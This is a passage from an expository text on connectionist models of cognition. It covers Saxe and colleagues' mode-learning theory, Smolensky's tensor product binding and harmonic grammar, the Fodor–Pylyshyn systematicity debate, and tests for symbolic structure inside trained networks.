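Suppose a word has ten neighbours, each seen once and each overlapping with it by 0.75, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the word occurred $F$ times and all its neighbours agree with it, the sum is $F + 7.5$. If nine disagree and one agrees, as with an exception like "give", the sum is $F - 6$. With $\sigma(x) = \tanh(x/2)$, and +1 as the correct answer, the outputs are as follows.

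| | Seen once | Seen 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours agree | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Nine of ten disagree | −0.46 | 0.89 |

Consistency makes a difference of 1.15 for the rare word and only 0.10 for the common one. Frequency and consistency contribute additively to the sum, and the interaction arises because $\sigma$ levels off. Many psychologists had taken the same interaction as evidence for separate rules and word memories.

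The equation describes a simpler network than the one that reads well. That simpler network uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection according to how often two units agree and never corrects errors. In a small example, a network trained this way pronounced "pint" with the vowel of "mint", while one trained with the delta rule pronounced it correctly. But under the delta rule, each training word contributes an error that changes as learning proceeds, so no simple formula gives the network's answer from the training words alone. Plaut and colleagues could still show that consistent words help and inconsistent words hurt, but they relied on simulations for networks with hidden layers.

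### A network that learns about living things

David Rumelhart devised a network that learns facts about plants and animals, and Timothy Rogers and McClelland later used it as the basis of a book on how people acquire concepts. The input is an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and the correct output is everything that completes the sentence, here "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". A first hidden layer forms a representation of the item, and a second combines this with the relation. Backpropagation trains all the weights.

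The network's representations of all items start out much alike. It separates plants from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one bird from another. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and the network makes childlike mistakes as it learns. *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which dogs were more common in training than other animals. For a while it labelled a goat "dog", because it could recognise an animal but could not yet tell one kind from another.

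Nobody programmed this order into the network, so it is a fair example of emergence. McCloskey's objection also applies, because the simulation shows that the network learns broad distinctions first but does not explain why. The cause might have been the training examples, the nonlinear response of the units, or the hidden layers.

### Splitting a table of facts into modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found the cause by simplifying the network until they could solve it exactly. They removed the relation units and kept one hidden layer. They also made every unit linear, which means that its activation equals its net input, without a threshold or curve. An input $\mathbf{x}$ then produces the output

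$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{W}^1\mathbf{x},$$

where $\mathbf{W}^1$ contains the weights into the hidden layer and $\mathbf{W}^2$ the weights out of it. The hidden layer adds nothing to what such a network can compute, because one layer of weights equal to the product $\mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{W}^1$ gives the same outputs. It does change how the network learns.

The table below adapts their example of four living things and gives each of them three properties.

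| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard method called singular value decomposition splits any such table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, $\mathbf{v}$, with a pattern over the properties, $\mathbf{u}$, and has a strength $s$. Adding up all the modes restores the table:

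$$\text{table} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, \mathbf{u}^\alpha \mathbf{v}^{\alpha T}.$$

Each strength is the square root of a score that comes from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, the two animals share two, the two plants share two, and an animal shares only one with a plant. The pattern that treats all items alike scores 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the pattern that contrasts animals with plants scores 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns that contrast canary with salmon and oak with rose each score 3 − 2 = 1.

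| Mode | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength | Contribution to "salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | + + + + | 2.65 | +1/4 |
| Animals against plants | + + − − | 1.73 | +1/4 |
| Canary against salmon | + − 0 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Oak against rose | 0 0 + − | 1 | 0 |

One item in four flies, so the mode that treats all items alike gives each item 1/4 for flying. Half of the animals fly and none of the plants do, so the animal–plant mode adds 1/4 for each animal and subtracts 1/4 for each plant. The canary–salmon mode then adds 1/2 for the canary and subtracts 1/2 for the salmon, giving the correct values of 1 and 0.

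### Why stronger modes come first

Saxe and colleagues proved that, starting from very small weights, the network learns each mode independently of the others. If $a_\alpha(t)$ is how much of mode $\alpha$ it has acquired by time $t$, then

$$a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha}{1 + \left(\frac{s_\alpha}{a_\alpha^0} - 1\right)e^{-2s_\alpha t/\tau}},$$

where $a_\alpha^0$ is the small amount present at the start and $\tau$ is a unit of time that grows as the learning rate shrinks. This is the solution of a simpler equation for the rate of change,

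$$\tau\,\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2a_\alpha\,(s_\alpha - a_\alpha).$$

The factor $s_\alpha - a_\alpha$ is what the network still has to learn about the mode. The factor $a_\alpha$ comes from the hidden layer. A mode passes through both layers of weights, and backpropagation changes each layer in proportion to the mode's strength in the other. Learning is very slow while the mode is weak in both layers, speeds up as the mode grows stronger in them, and slows again when little remains to learn. Early growth is exponential at a rate of $2s_\alpha/\tau$, so modes with larger $s_\alpha$ start growing rapidly sooner.

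The next table applies the equation to the four living things, with a starting amount of 0.001 for every mode.

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | All alike | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | Output for "salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

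At time 3 the network has almost fully separated animals from plants but has learned little about how a canary differs from a salmon. It therefore gives the salmon about a third of a full "yes" for flying, although no salmon in its training data flew. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones. The network makes this mistake because learning what most animals have in common reduces its total error fastest, even though it temporarily makes the answer about one animal worse.

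A linear network without a hidden layer learns the same table differently. Its equation is $\tau\,db/dt = s - b$, so at any moment every mode has covered the same fraction of the distance to its final value. If the network starts from zero, the contributions of +1/4, +1/4 and −1/2 always cancel, and its output for whether the salmon can fly stays at zero. Both networks end with the same answers and neither has nonlinear units, so the equations show more clearly than a simulation alone could that the order of learning must come from the hidden layer together with the unequal strengths of the modes.

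The same solution predicts how the network will generalise a new fact to other items. Suppose it learns that an oak has some new property, and changes only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. If it has acquired only the mode that treats all items alike, it attributes the property equally to all four items. Once it also has the animal–plant mode, its output for the property is still 1 for the rose but only 0.21 for the canary. When it has all four modes, the output falls to 0.37 for the rose and 0.14 for the canary. Children also tend to generalise more narrowly as they grow older.

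The theory describes modes and, by design, does not determine the individual hidden units. Two networks that start from different small random weights end up with different units but nearly the same similarities between items, because one hidden layer is approximately a rotated version of the other. Networks that start from large weights can give the same outputs with different similarities. This is a more precise version of the observation that networks with different weights often organise their hidden layers similarly, and it specifies when that observation should fail.

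Even the modes are not always unique. In the example, the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes have equal strength, so they can be replaced by one mode that sets canary and oak against salmon and rose, and another that sets canary and rose against salmon and oak. Both pairs describe the same network behaviour. "Bird against fish" is the natural label for a human reader, but nothing in the network favours the canary–salmon mode it describes. If the two modes differed in strength, only the original pair would be valid.

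### How far the solution extends

The derivation assumes linear units, very small starting weights, and a learning rate low enough that the network sees many examples before its weights change much. It also assumes that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, as when each item has its own input unit. Pictures would violate this last assumption, because a canary looks more like a robin than like an oak even before any learning.

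A network learns broad distinctions first only if they are the stronger modes in the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that they are for data from a branching tree, in which properties pass from ancestors to descendants and occasionally change along the way. But adults usually name things at an intermediate level ("bird" rather than "animal" or "robin"), and in some experiments with artificial categories people learn that level first. The theory can accommodate this if birds differ enough from other animals, because the intermediate distinction is then the stronger one. Since the theory can explain either order, testing it properly requires data measured from what children encounter, rather than data a researcher constructed to have the right structure.

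A result that is easier to test concerns networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights. In these networks, the table of similarities between outputs should equal the square of the table of similarities between hidden patterns, so broad categories should be more distinct in behaviour than in neural activity. Saxe and colleagues mention some evidence for this from brain recordings, but note that nobody had tested the exact relation in detail.

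Saxe and colleagues base their case for nonlinear networks mainly on resemblance. They plot the path of each item's hidden pattern during learning, and the linear solution branches in the same order as Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear simulation. The same cause is therefore probably at work in both, but the two could still differ by any amount in other ways. The linear network also cannot do everything that Rumelhart's does. When the relation is "can", Rumelhart's network treats all the plants as nearly identical, because all they can do is grow, but it keeps them apart for other relations. Saxe and colleagues list this kind of context-dependent computation among the things that need nonlinear units.

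Language models are much further from the assumptions because they are nonlinear and receive text instead of a table of properties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which cites the work of Saxe and colleagues, proposes a related kind of explanation, tracing the hierarchical arrangement of concepts to statistics about which words occur together. This would not establish whether a transformer learns distinctions in the order, and at the speeds, that the linear equation gives.

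### Should a theory start from the structure or from the network?

The mathematics does not settle whether a category tree is part of the mechanism or only a summary of what the mechanism has learned. Two groups of researchers debated this in companion articles in 2010. Thomas Griffiths and his co-authors defended structured probabilistic models, which treat learning as a choice among explicit structures. To learn about living things, such a model considers candidate structures $S$, such as different category trees, and weighs them by Bayes' rule,

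$$P(S \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid S)\,P(S),$$

so that a structure gains support if it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed properties likely. Researchers usually offer these models as accounts at Marr's computational level and leave the mechanism for later.

McClelland and colleagues replied that the structures are only approximate descriptions of what simpler processes produce, useful at times but often misleading. Predatory birds, fish and mammals, for example, share some properties across different branches of the tree, and so do their prey. A model limited to one tree will misrepresent this, whereas the weights of a network can hold a blend of structures. They also argued that theorists cannot safely leave the mechanism for later, because a mistaken idea of what people are trying to do would mislead everyone who works on the later steps.

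McClelland and colleagues illustrated the danger with infants of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place. When an experimenter hides the toy somewhere else in full view, the infants still reach for the old place. The traditional explanation is that the infants do not yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues favoured a model in which a memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the toy being hidden. The model correctly predicted that infants would sometimes make the error even when no toy was hidden, and that changing their posture between reaches could remove it. These results are good evidence against explaining this error by a belief about objects, but much weaker evidence about adult knowledge of animals, where people can state some of their categories and reason from them.

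Later work by Saxe and colleagues, including McClelland, partly supports each side. They generated properties from trees, rings and other explicit structures, and showed that a linear network acquires modes that reflect each one. For a ring, the modes are smooth waves around the circle, and the network learns the lowest-frequency wave first. The explicit structure therefore correctly describes the source of the data and helps explain what the network learns. But the network never compares a tree with a ring, and it can learn a distinction that cuts across a tree, such as the one between male and female.

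Griffiths took a similar position with different co-authors in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). They keep symbolic systems as descriptions of the problems that people and networks solve, and use neural networks to explain the mechanism. They argue that networks now show abilities that once seemed to require symbols in the head, including combining familiar ideas in new ways and producing new sentences. In one study, about 67% of the sentences generated by the language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training text shared. Networks can also learn from few examples if they have first been trained on many related tasks.

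They add that these networks learn from text, computer code and mathematics, all of which people produce with symbolic systems. Grammar therefore still helps explain why a language model behaves as it does, even if the model contains no grammar rules. However, language models need far more data than people do. Children learn language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions, and models trained on only as many words as a child encounters have much weaker linguistic abilities.

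McClelland and colleagues had gone further in 2010 and questioned whether learning a language means finding grammatical rules at all, so the two camps still differ over how to describe the problem. On the mechanism, the 2025 argument does more to weaken old evidence than to support a new theory. If networks and symbol systems can both produce novel sentences, then such sentences cannot show whether a mind uses symbols. They cannot show whether a network does either, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that some networks may turn out to implement symbolic systems. They call for experiments that change a network's internal states to find out.

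## Networks designed to hold symbol structures

Researchers can design a network whose activity encodes a sentence, rather than search a trained network for symbols, and then prove how the symbols relate to the units. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky has worked on this since the 1980s. He wanted networks to gain the power of symbol systems without becoming mere hardware for them, and philosophers argued through the 1990s about whether this was possible.

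### Exact laws below the level of concepts

In 1988 Smolensky placed his theory on a "subconceptual" level between neurons and symbols. Descriptions on the conceptual level use the concepts people consciously think with, such as "coffee" or "past tense". Descriptions on the subconceptual level use the activations of units, which stand for much finer features, such as "vowel, then voiced sound, then end of word" in the past tense network. He did not identify these units with neurons, because connectionist networks leave out too much of what neuroscientists know about the brain.

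Smolensky's main hypothesis was that complete, formal and precise descriptions of intuitive thought are generally feasible only on the subconceptual level, so a description in terms of concepts has to leave something out, stay informal or be slightly wrong. He compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a ball very well but fail for an electron, while quantum mechanics covers both and explains why Newton's laws work for balls. Smolensky likewise treated symbolic accounts as approximations, and he wanted network theorists to find out where they hold and why. He wrote that his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat" if symbolic programs turned out to be exact and complete accounts of what people do.

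He made an exception for people who consciously follow rules. A beginner who works through memorised instructions behaves much like a symbolic program, so a conceptual description can be reasonably precise. With practice, connections form that produce the answer before the beginner can recall the first instruction, and that description becomes less precise.

Smolensky illustrates an approximate symbol with the example of coffee. Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder would include features such as "burnt odour", but also "brown liquid with curved sides" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Starting from a can with coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different remainder. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee, whereas a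 symbolic program has one symbol that recurs unchanged. The patterns are similar enough to have similar effects, so "coffee" is still a useful label for them.

### Binding words to roles

Features alone can't represent who did what to whom. Suppose a network represents "cats" as (3, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 2) over two units. The obvious way to represent both words is to add the patterns, which gives (4, 3) in either order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore have the same representation, (4, 3) plus the pattern for "chase", so no later part of the network can recover which animal is chasing the other.

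Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved the problem by binding each word to a role before adding. The word is the filler, and the role also has a pattern, say (1, 1) for the chaser and (1, −1) for the one it chases. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, so two filler units and two role units need four binding units. For "cats chase dogs", the binding units hold

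$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes(1,\,1)+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\otimes(1,\,-1)=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For "dogs chase cats", they hold

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is the plain sum (4, 3) in both cases, and the second column distinguishes the sentences.

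To find the chaser in the first sentence, multiply each row by the chaser's role pattern, add, and divide by 2. The top row gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the bottom row gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is the pattern for "cats". Using (1, −1) instead gives (1, 2), the pattern for "dogs". In general, if a structure is $\mathbf{s} = \sum_k \mathbf{f}_k \otimes \mathbf{r}_k$, a suitable unbinding vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ recovers filler $i$:

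$$\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i=\sum_k \mathbf{f}_k\,(\mathbf{r}_k\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)=\mathbf{f}_i.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ must have a dot product of 1 with its own role pattern and 0 with every other. Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Recovery is less accurate if the roles are similar and a network unbinds with the role pattern itself. Suppose the chaser's role is (1, 0) and the other role is (0.6, 0.8). Unbinding "cats chase dogs" with (1, 0) then gives (3.6, 2.2), which is "cats" plus 0.6 times "dogs". The correct unbinding vector, (1, −0.75), removes "dogs" completely. A network without this vector will partly confuse the two animals, and the angle between the roles determines how much. An ordinary list of words doesn't have errors of this kind, so they are a good example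 of a numerical law explaining where a symbolic description goes wrong.

The method needs more units as structures grow. Two role units allow only two independent roles, so adding a separate role for the verb requires a third unit. In "Mary knows that cats chase dogs", the pattern for the inner sentence becomes a filler, and binding the pattern's four numbers to another two-number role produces eight numbers. If the designer doesn't provide enough units, the roles overlap and recovery of the fillers gets gradually worse.

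Choosing the roles is also difficult. If a network adds the patterns for "cats chase dogs" and "owls chase mice", the total is the same as for "cats chase mice" and "owls chase dogs". Roles that include the neighbouring word, such as "chaser of dogs", avoid this. Smolensky showed that the past tense network had already used such roles, because its triples bind each sound to the role of standing between two particular neighbours. Such roles can still give two different words the same pattern, as they did for "albal" and "albalbal".

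### Harmony and a grammar that tolerates violations

A way of representing sentences is not yet a way of processing them. For that, Smolensky used a quantity called harmony, which measures how well a network's activations fit its connections:

$$H=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i\,a_j.$$

The sum runs over pairs of connected units, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the units' activations and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them. A positive weight adds to the harmony when both units are on, and a negative weight subtracts from it. Harmony is the quantity $E$ in Hopfield's memory network with the sign reversed.

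Such a network moves towards higher harmony because of how its units update. The terms in $H$ that involve unit $i$ add up to its activation times its net input. A unit with a threshold of zero switches on when its net input is positive and off when it is negative, and either change raises $H$. No update can therefore lower the harmony, provided that the weights are equal in both directions and the units update one at a time. The network eventually stops in a state that changing any single unit cannot improve. A better state may still exist, so Smolensky's networks change their units partly at random and reduce the randomness as they settle.

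Each connection therefore acts as a soft constraint, which other connections can override. A small grammar for weather verbs needs one unit for a verb, one for a real subject such as "Maria", one for the meaningless "it" of "it rains", and one that is always on. The verb has a connection of +3 to each kind of subject. A connection of −4 between "Maria" and "it" discourages double subjects, and a connection of −2 from the always-on unit to "it" discourages words without a meaning. In a second version, the verb's two connections are +1 instead of +3.

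| Sentence | Harmony, verb weights of 3 | Harmony, verb weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rains" | 0 | 0 |
| "It rains" | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| "Maria sings" | 3 | 1 |
| "Maria it sings" | 3 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 0 | 1 + 1 − 4 − 2 = −4 |

The verb is on from the start, and "Maria" is on only if the message has a singer. With verb weights of 3, the net input to "it" is +1 for the weather verb, so the network settles on "it rains". With weights of 1, the net input is −1, so the network leaves out the subject, as Italian does in "piove". "Every word should have a meaning" is false as a strict rule of English, but it can be true of both languages as a constraint if a stronger, conflicting constraint overrides it in English.

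These units stand for whole words, but the same arithmetic works when a sentence is a sum of tensor products. Harmony multiplies activations two at a time. If the network's state is $\sum_k \mathbf{v}_k$, with one pattern $\mathbf{v}_k$ for each bound word, and $\mathbf{W}$ is the table of weights, then

$$H=\tfrac12\sum_k \mathbf{v}_k^{T}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}_k+\sum_{k<l}\mathbf{v}_k^{T}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}_l.$$

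Each bound word has a number, as does each pair, and each number works like a weighted grammatical constraint. Géraldine Legendre, Yoshiro Miyata and Smolensky called this kind of theory harmonic grammar in 1990. The equation is exact, so it links network and grammar more strongly than Smolensky's quantum analogy would suggest. A linguist can use it to work out how the network ranks structures, but not whether a particular run will reach the best one.

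Smolensky later developed Optimality Theory with Alan Prince, the linguist who had criticized the past tense network with Pinker. They replaced the weights of harmonic grammar with a strict ranking of constraints. With weights, two violations of 2 each outweigh one of 3, but under a strict ranking no number of violations of lower-ranked constraints can outweigh one violation of a higher-ranked constraint. Linguists could use Optimality Theory without referring to a network, so its success in linguistics is weak evidence about what networks or brains do.

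### A network that obeys Ohm's law until it can't

Smolensky's best illustration of his 1988 position was a harmony network he built with Mary Riley to answer questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One group of units represents whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Each unit in a second group represents one combination that the laws of circuits allow. Ohm's law is spread over all the units for permitted combinations of current, voltage and resistance, and no single unit contains it.

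Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably reaches the correct answer. Its units change hundreds of times along the way, but now and then part of the network settles on part of the solution. These parts settle into place in essentially the same order as the steps of a rule-based program, so an observer could easily conclude that the network contains the rules.

If the given facts contradict each other, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit laws as possible, whereas in strict logic anything follows from a contradiction. If it has too little time, it becomes more likely to give a wrong answer. Smolensky could therefore state the conditions under which "the network applies Ohm's law" is accurate, and use the harmony function to explain what the network does under other conditions. Few descriptions of networks have limits this clear. But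 the circuit was small, and Riley and Smolensky had built in the network's expertise, so it did not have to learn it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued that connectionists face a dilemma. People who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. If a network has one unit for each thought, its designer can include the first thought and leave out the second, so the architecture doesn't explain why the two abilities always occur together. The designer could instead give the network representations with parts, and processes that respond to how the parts fit together, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said that the network would then only implement a symbol system.

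Smolensky replied that the first half of this argument applies only to networks that use a single unit for each item. In a tensor product network, the operation that binds "cats" to the chaser's role works for any filler and any role, so four binding units that can hold one sentence can also hold the sentence with the chaser and the chased swapped.

His answer to the second half was that such a network need not process its symbols the way a symbolic program does. Changing the signs in the second column of one cat-and-dog matrix produces the other, so a layer with four connections, two of +1 and two of −1, can swap chaser and chased for every possible pair of animals. A symbolic program would copy the first word somewhere, move the second into its place, and put the first where the second had been, whereas the network never isolates either word.

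In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini used Smolensky's work to argue that connectionists can explain systematic thought without implementing a classical system. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument failed, but that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, did not refute their conclusion.

### Can a recoverable part cause anything?

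In their reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected to the way tensor products contain their parts. When "cats chase dogs" is printed, the word "cats" is on the page, and a machine can respond to it. The four binding units hold 4, 2, 3 and −1, but the pattern for cats as chaser, 3, 3, 1 and 1, doesn't occur anywhere in the network. An analyst can calculate it, but Fodor and McLaughlin denied that a part which is only recoverable could cause anything. They also wanted systematic thought to follow from the architecture as a matter of law, since a network that can be systematic might also not be. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley noted that, if they were right, it was doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

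In his 1995 reply, Smolensky largely accepted the point about causes. The algorithm that produces the behaviour operates on activations, not on parts such as "cats". But he held that the parts are still needed to explain which function the network computes. The sign-changing layer supports his view. Someone could list all four of its multiplications without saying that it reverses who chases whom, for animals nobody has tried as well as for cats and dogs.

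He may have conceded more than he needed to. Suppose "mice" is (0, 3), and an experimenter replaces cats with mice by adding the difference, (−3, 2), bound to the chaser's role. The state becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-3&-3\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four activations have changed. Unbinding the chaser now gives (0, 3), and unbinding the chased animal still gives (1, 2). Later parts of the network that depend on the chaser will respond to mice, and the response of those that depend on the chased animal will not change. By the standard of intervention, the part makes a difference even though no unit is dedicated to it. Similarly, the signals of many radio stations add up to a single voltage in an antenna, and a tuned receiver responds to just one station's signal.

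Fodor and McLaughlin were right that recovering a part proves very little. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" is also the sum of (4, 3) bound to (1, 0) and (2, −1) bound to (0, 1), so an analyst who assumed those roles would recover two different fillers. The division into cats and dogs is right only if later connections respond to it. A designer can make sure that they do, but in a trained network someone has to check whether they do.

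Their demand for a law is harder to meet, but symbol systems don't meet it either. A tensor product network can always represent the reversed sentence, but badly chosen weights could prevent it from drawing conclusions from that sentence. A programmer could also write a classical program that rejects every sentence beginning with "dogs". Both theories need an extra assumption about how evolution or learning sets up the processing.

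### Would success abolish the symbols?

Stephen Stich thought Smolensky had underestimated how radical his own position was. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's 1988 paper, Stich pointed out that if quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is false. Likewise, if exact laws of thought exist only on the subconceptual level, symbolic psychology is false, however useful it may be.

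A false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but astronomers who accepted Copernicus's theory still believed in the planets. Chemists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, but when the kinetic theory explained it by the motion of molecules instead, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich's test was whether anything in the new theory could be identified with the objects of the old one. He thought that mental symbols, like caloric, would turn out not to exist. When someone retrains a network to answer "no" instead of "yes" to a question, weights change all over the network, and there is generally no group of units that stands for the proposition both before and after.

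Tensor products weaken this argument as it applies to what a network is currently representing. The pattern for cats as chaser is a definite item in the new theory, and one could identify it with a symbol in the old one. Tensor products are less effective against Stich's retraining example, which concerns knowledge stored in the weights. Smolensky rejected elimination because successful lower-level theories usually explain why higher-level ones work and where they fail. He also thought that scientists should state their knowledge of language as laws, even if a speaker's knowledge consists of connection strengths.

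Paul Verschure made nearly the opposite complaint, that subsymbolic models such as NETtalk still depend completely on the symbolic level of description. *Connectionist explanation* reaches this conclusion by analysing NETtalk, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's network for pronouncing written English. NETtalk's design makes the worry easy to understand. The network takes in seven letters at a time, with a separate unit for each letter in each position, and its output units stand for phonetic features such as "nasal". People had already divided spelling into letters and speech into phonetic features before the network learned anything.

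Smolensky conceded in 1988 that modellers generally took their features from existing theories, so his approach could not replace those theories in the short term. His tensor products have the same weakness, since someone has to decide that a sentence has a chaser and a chased. A symbolic description will tend to fit a network whose inputs and outputs already encode symbols. In Verschure's view, this does not favour symbolic theories, because they also depend on categories that the designer chose and the system did not learn from its own experience.

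### Symbolic programs inside a transformer

In 1988 Smolensky had also sketched how a network might follow explicit rules. Its memory would store rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The memory would complete patterns, so a situation that matched the condition would retrieve the whole rule, including the action. He admitted that nobody could yet build this for rules stated in ordinary language.

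In 2024 Smolensky, Roland Fernandez and colleagues built transformers that run programs made of if–then rules. They designed a programming language for such rules and wrote compilers that turn each program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. Attention finds material that matches a rule's condition. The researchers also proved that the language is Turing universal, so with enough memory it can express any computation a digital computer can perform.

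For these transformers, the symbolic description is exact and covers everything the program was meant to do. They are closer to the implementation view than to the approximation view that Smolensky defended in 1988. They also remove one argument against symbolic accounts of language models, that a transformer cannot be following rules because it only multiplies and adds numbers. They don't show that training on text ever produces such weights. Like the two exclusive-or networks, a trained transformer and a compiled one could give identical answers by different methods. Smolensky's proofs about tensor products are the same kind of evidence. They establish that a link between units and symbols can exist, and researchers have since had to look for one in networks that nobody designed to have it.

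Whether the human brain runs a symbolic machine is a separate question. Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that answering it requires knowing the brain's computational architecture, which lies between the algorithm and the hardware and is missing from Marr's three levels. A computational architecture is the set of organised components that enables the hardware to follow the algorithm. In an ordinary computer, these are the processor and the memory. Smolensky and colleagues' compilers in effect supply a transformer with such components, but the brain was not built by a compiler, so researchers have to find its architecture by studying neurons.

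Piccinini concludes that this evidence rules out the classical language of thought, in which the mind processes digital symbols much as a computer does. He thinks it supports a nonclassical version, in which some neural representations share part of the structure of natural language but the brain encodes and processes them nondigitally. If he is right, Fodor and Pylyshyn left out the possibility that a system could have language-like parts without being hardware for a classical symbol machine. Piccinini does not offer a detailed model of such a system, but a tensor product network with graded activations is a fairly good model of what one might look like.

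## Symbol structures found in trained networks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and a colleague (2026) looked for tensor products inside ordinary trained networks. They fitted a tensor product formula to a trained network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the network still gave the right output.

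### A formula in place of an encoder

Their first example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder reads the list and produces a vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only that vector and writes the reversed list. The researchers trained ten copies from different random weights, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The 64 numbers must therefore record which letters the list contains and the position of each.

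The formula for the encoder's vector $\mathbf{E}$ is

$$\mathbf{E} \approx \mathbf{W}\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the vector for a letter, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ stretch, rotate and shift the sum to match the network's own coordinates. A training program adjusts all of these until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's on 50,000 lists. For a new list, the formula needs only the letters and their roles. The decoder then receives the formula's vector without any retraining, and the replacement counts as a success only if the decoder writes the whole reversed list correctly.

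The researchers have to specify the roles. They compared five schemes, shown here for the letter M in the list Q M Z C.

| Scheme | Role of M | Number of roles | Result for the reversing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | 6 | Poor |
| Position from the right | Third from last | 6 | Nearly as good as both ends |
| Position from both ends | Second from left, third from right | 21 | At least 99.98% correct in every run |
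| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than both ends |
| No position | Present | 1 | Very poor |

Positions from the right suit this task because the last letter has to come out first. The neighbour roles from the past tense network gave the formula far more numbers to adjust than positions from both ends did, yet they did worse, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the good fit.

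The formula could easily have failed, because it requires a change of one letter to have the same effect on the vector whatever the other letters are. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this property directly in recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. If it holds, the network's own vectors should obey sums such as

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle - \langle 3\,1\,0\rangle + \langle 3\,5\,0\rangle \approx \langle 2\,5\,7\rangle.$$

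In 99.2% of such sums, the closest vector among those of all the candidate sequences was the predicted one.

The best scheme in the table constrains the network less than it seems to. Counting a letter's position from both ends also determines the length of the list, since only a four-letter list has a letter that is second from the left and third from the right. The formula could therefore encode positions in unrelated ways for each length, and the replacement test wouldn't detect it.

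Smolensky suggested in 1990 that networks might learn such codes, but he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the replacement method and applied it to recurrent networks. In 2020, Soulos and the same group added a way to edit single parts of a vector and a version of the method that finds its own roles. The 2026 paper extends this work to other kinds of network, including large language models.

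### Four kinds of network and seven language models

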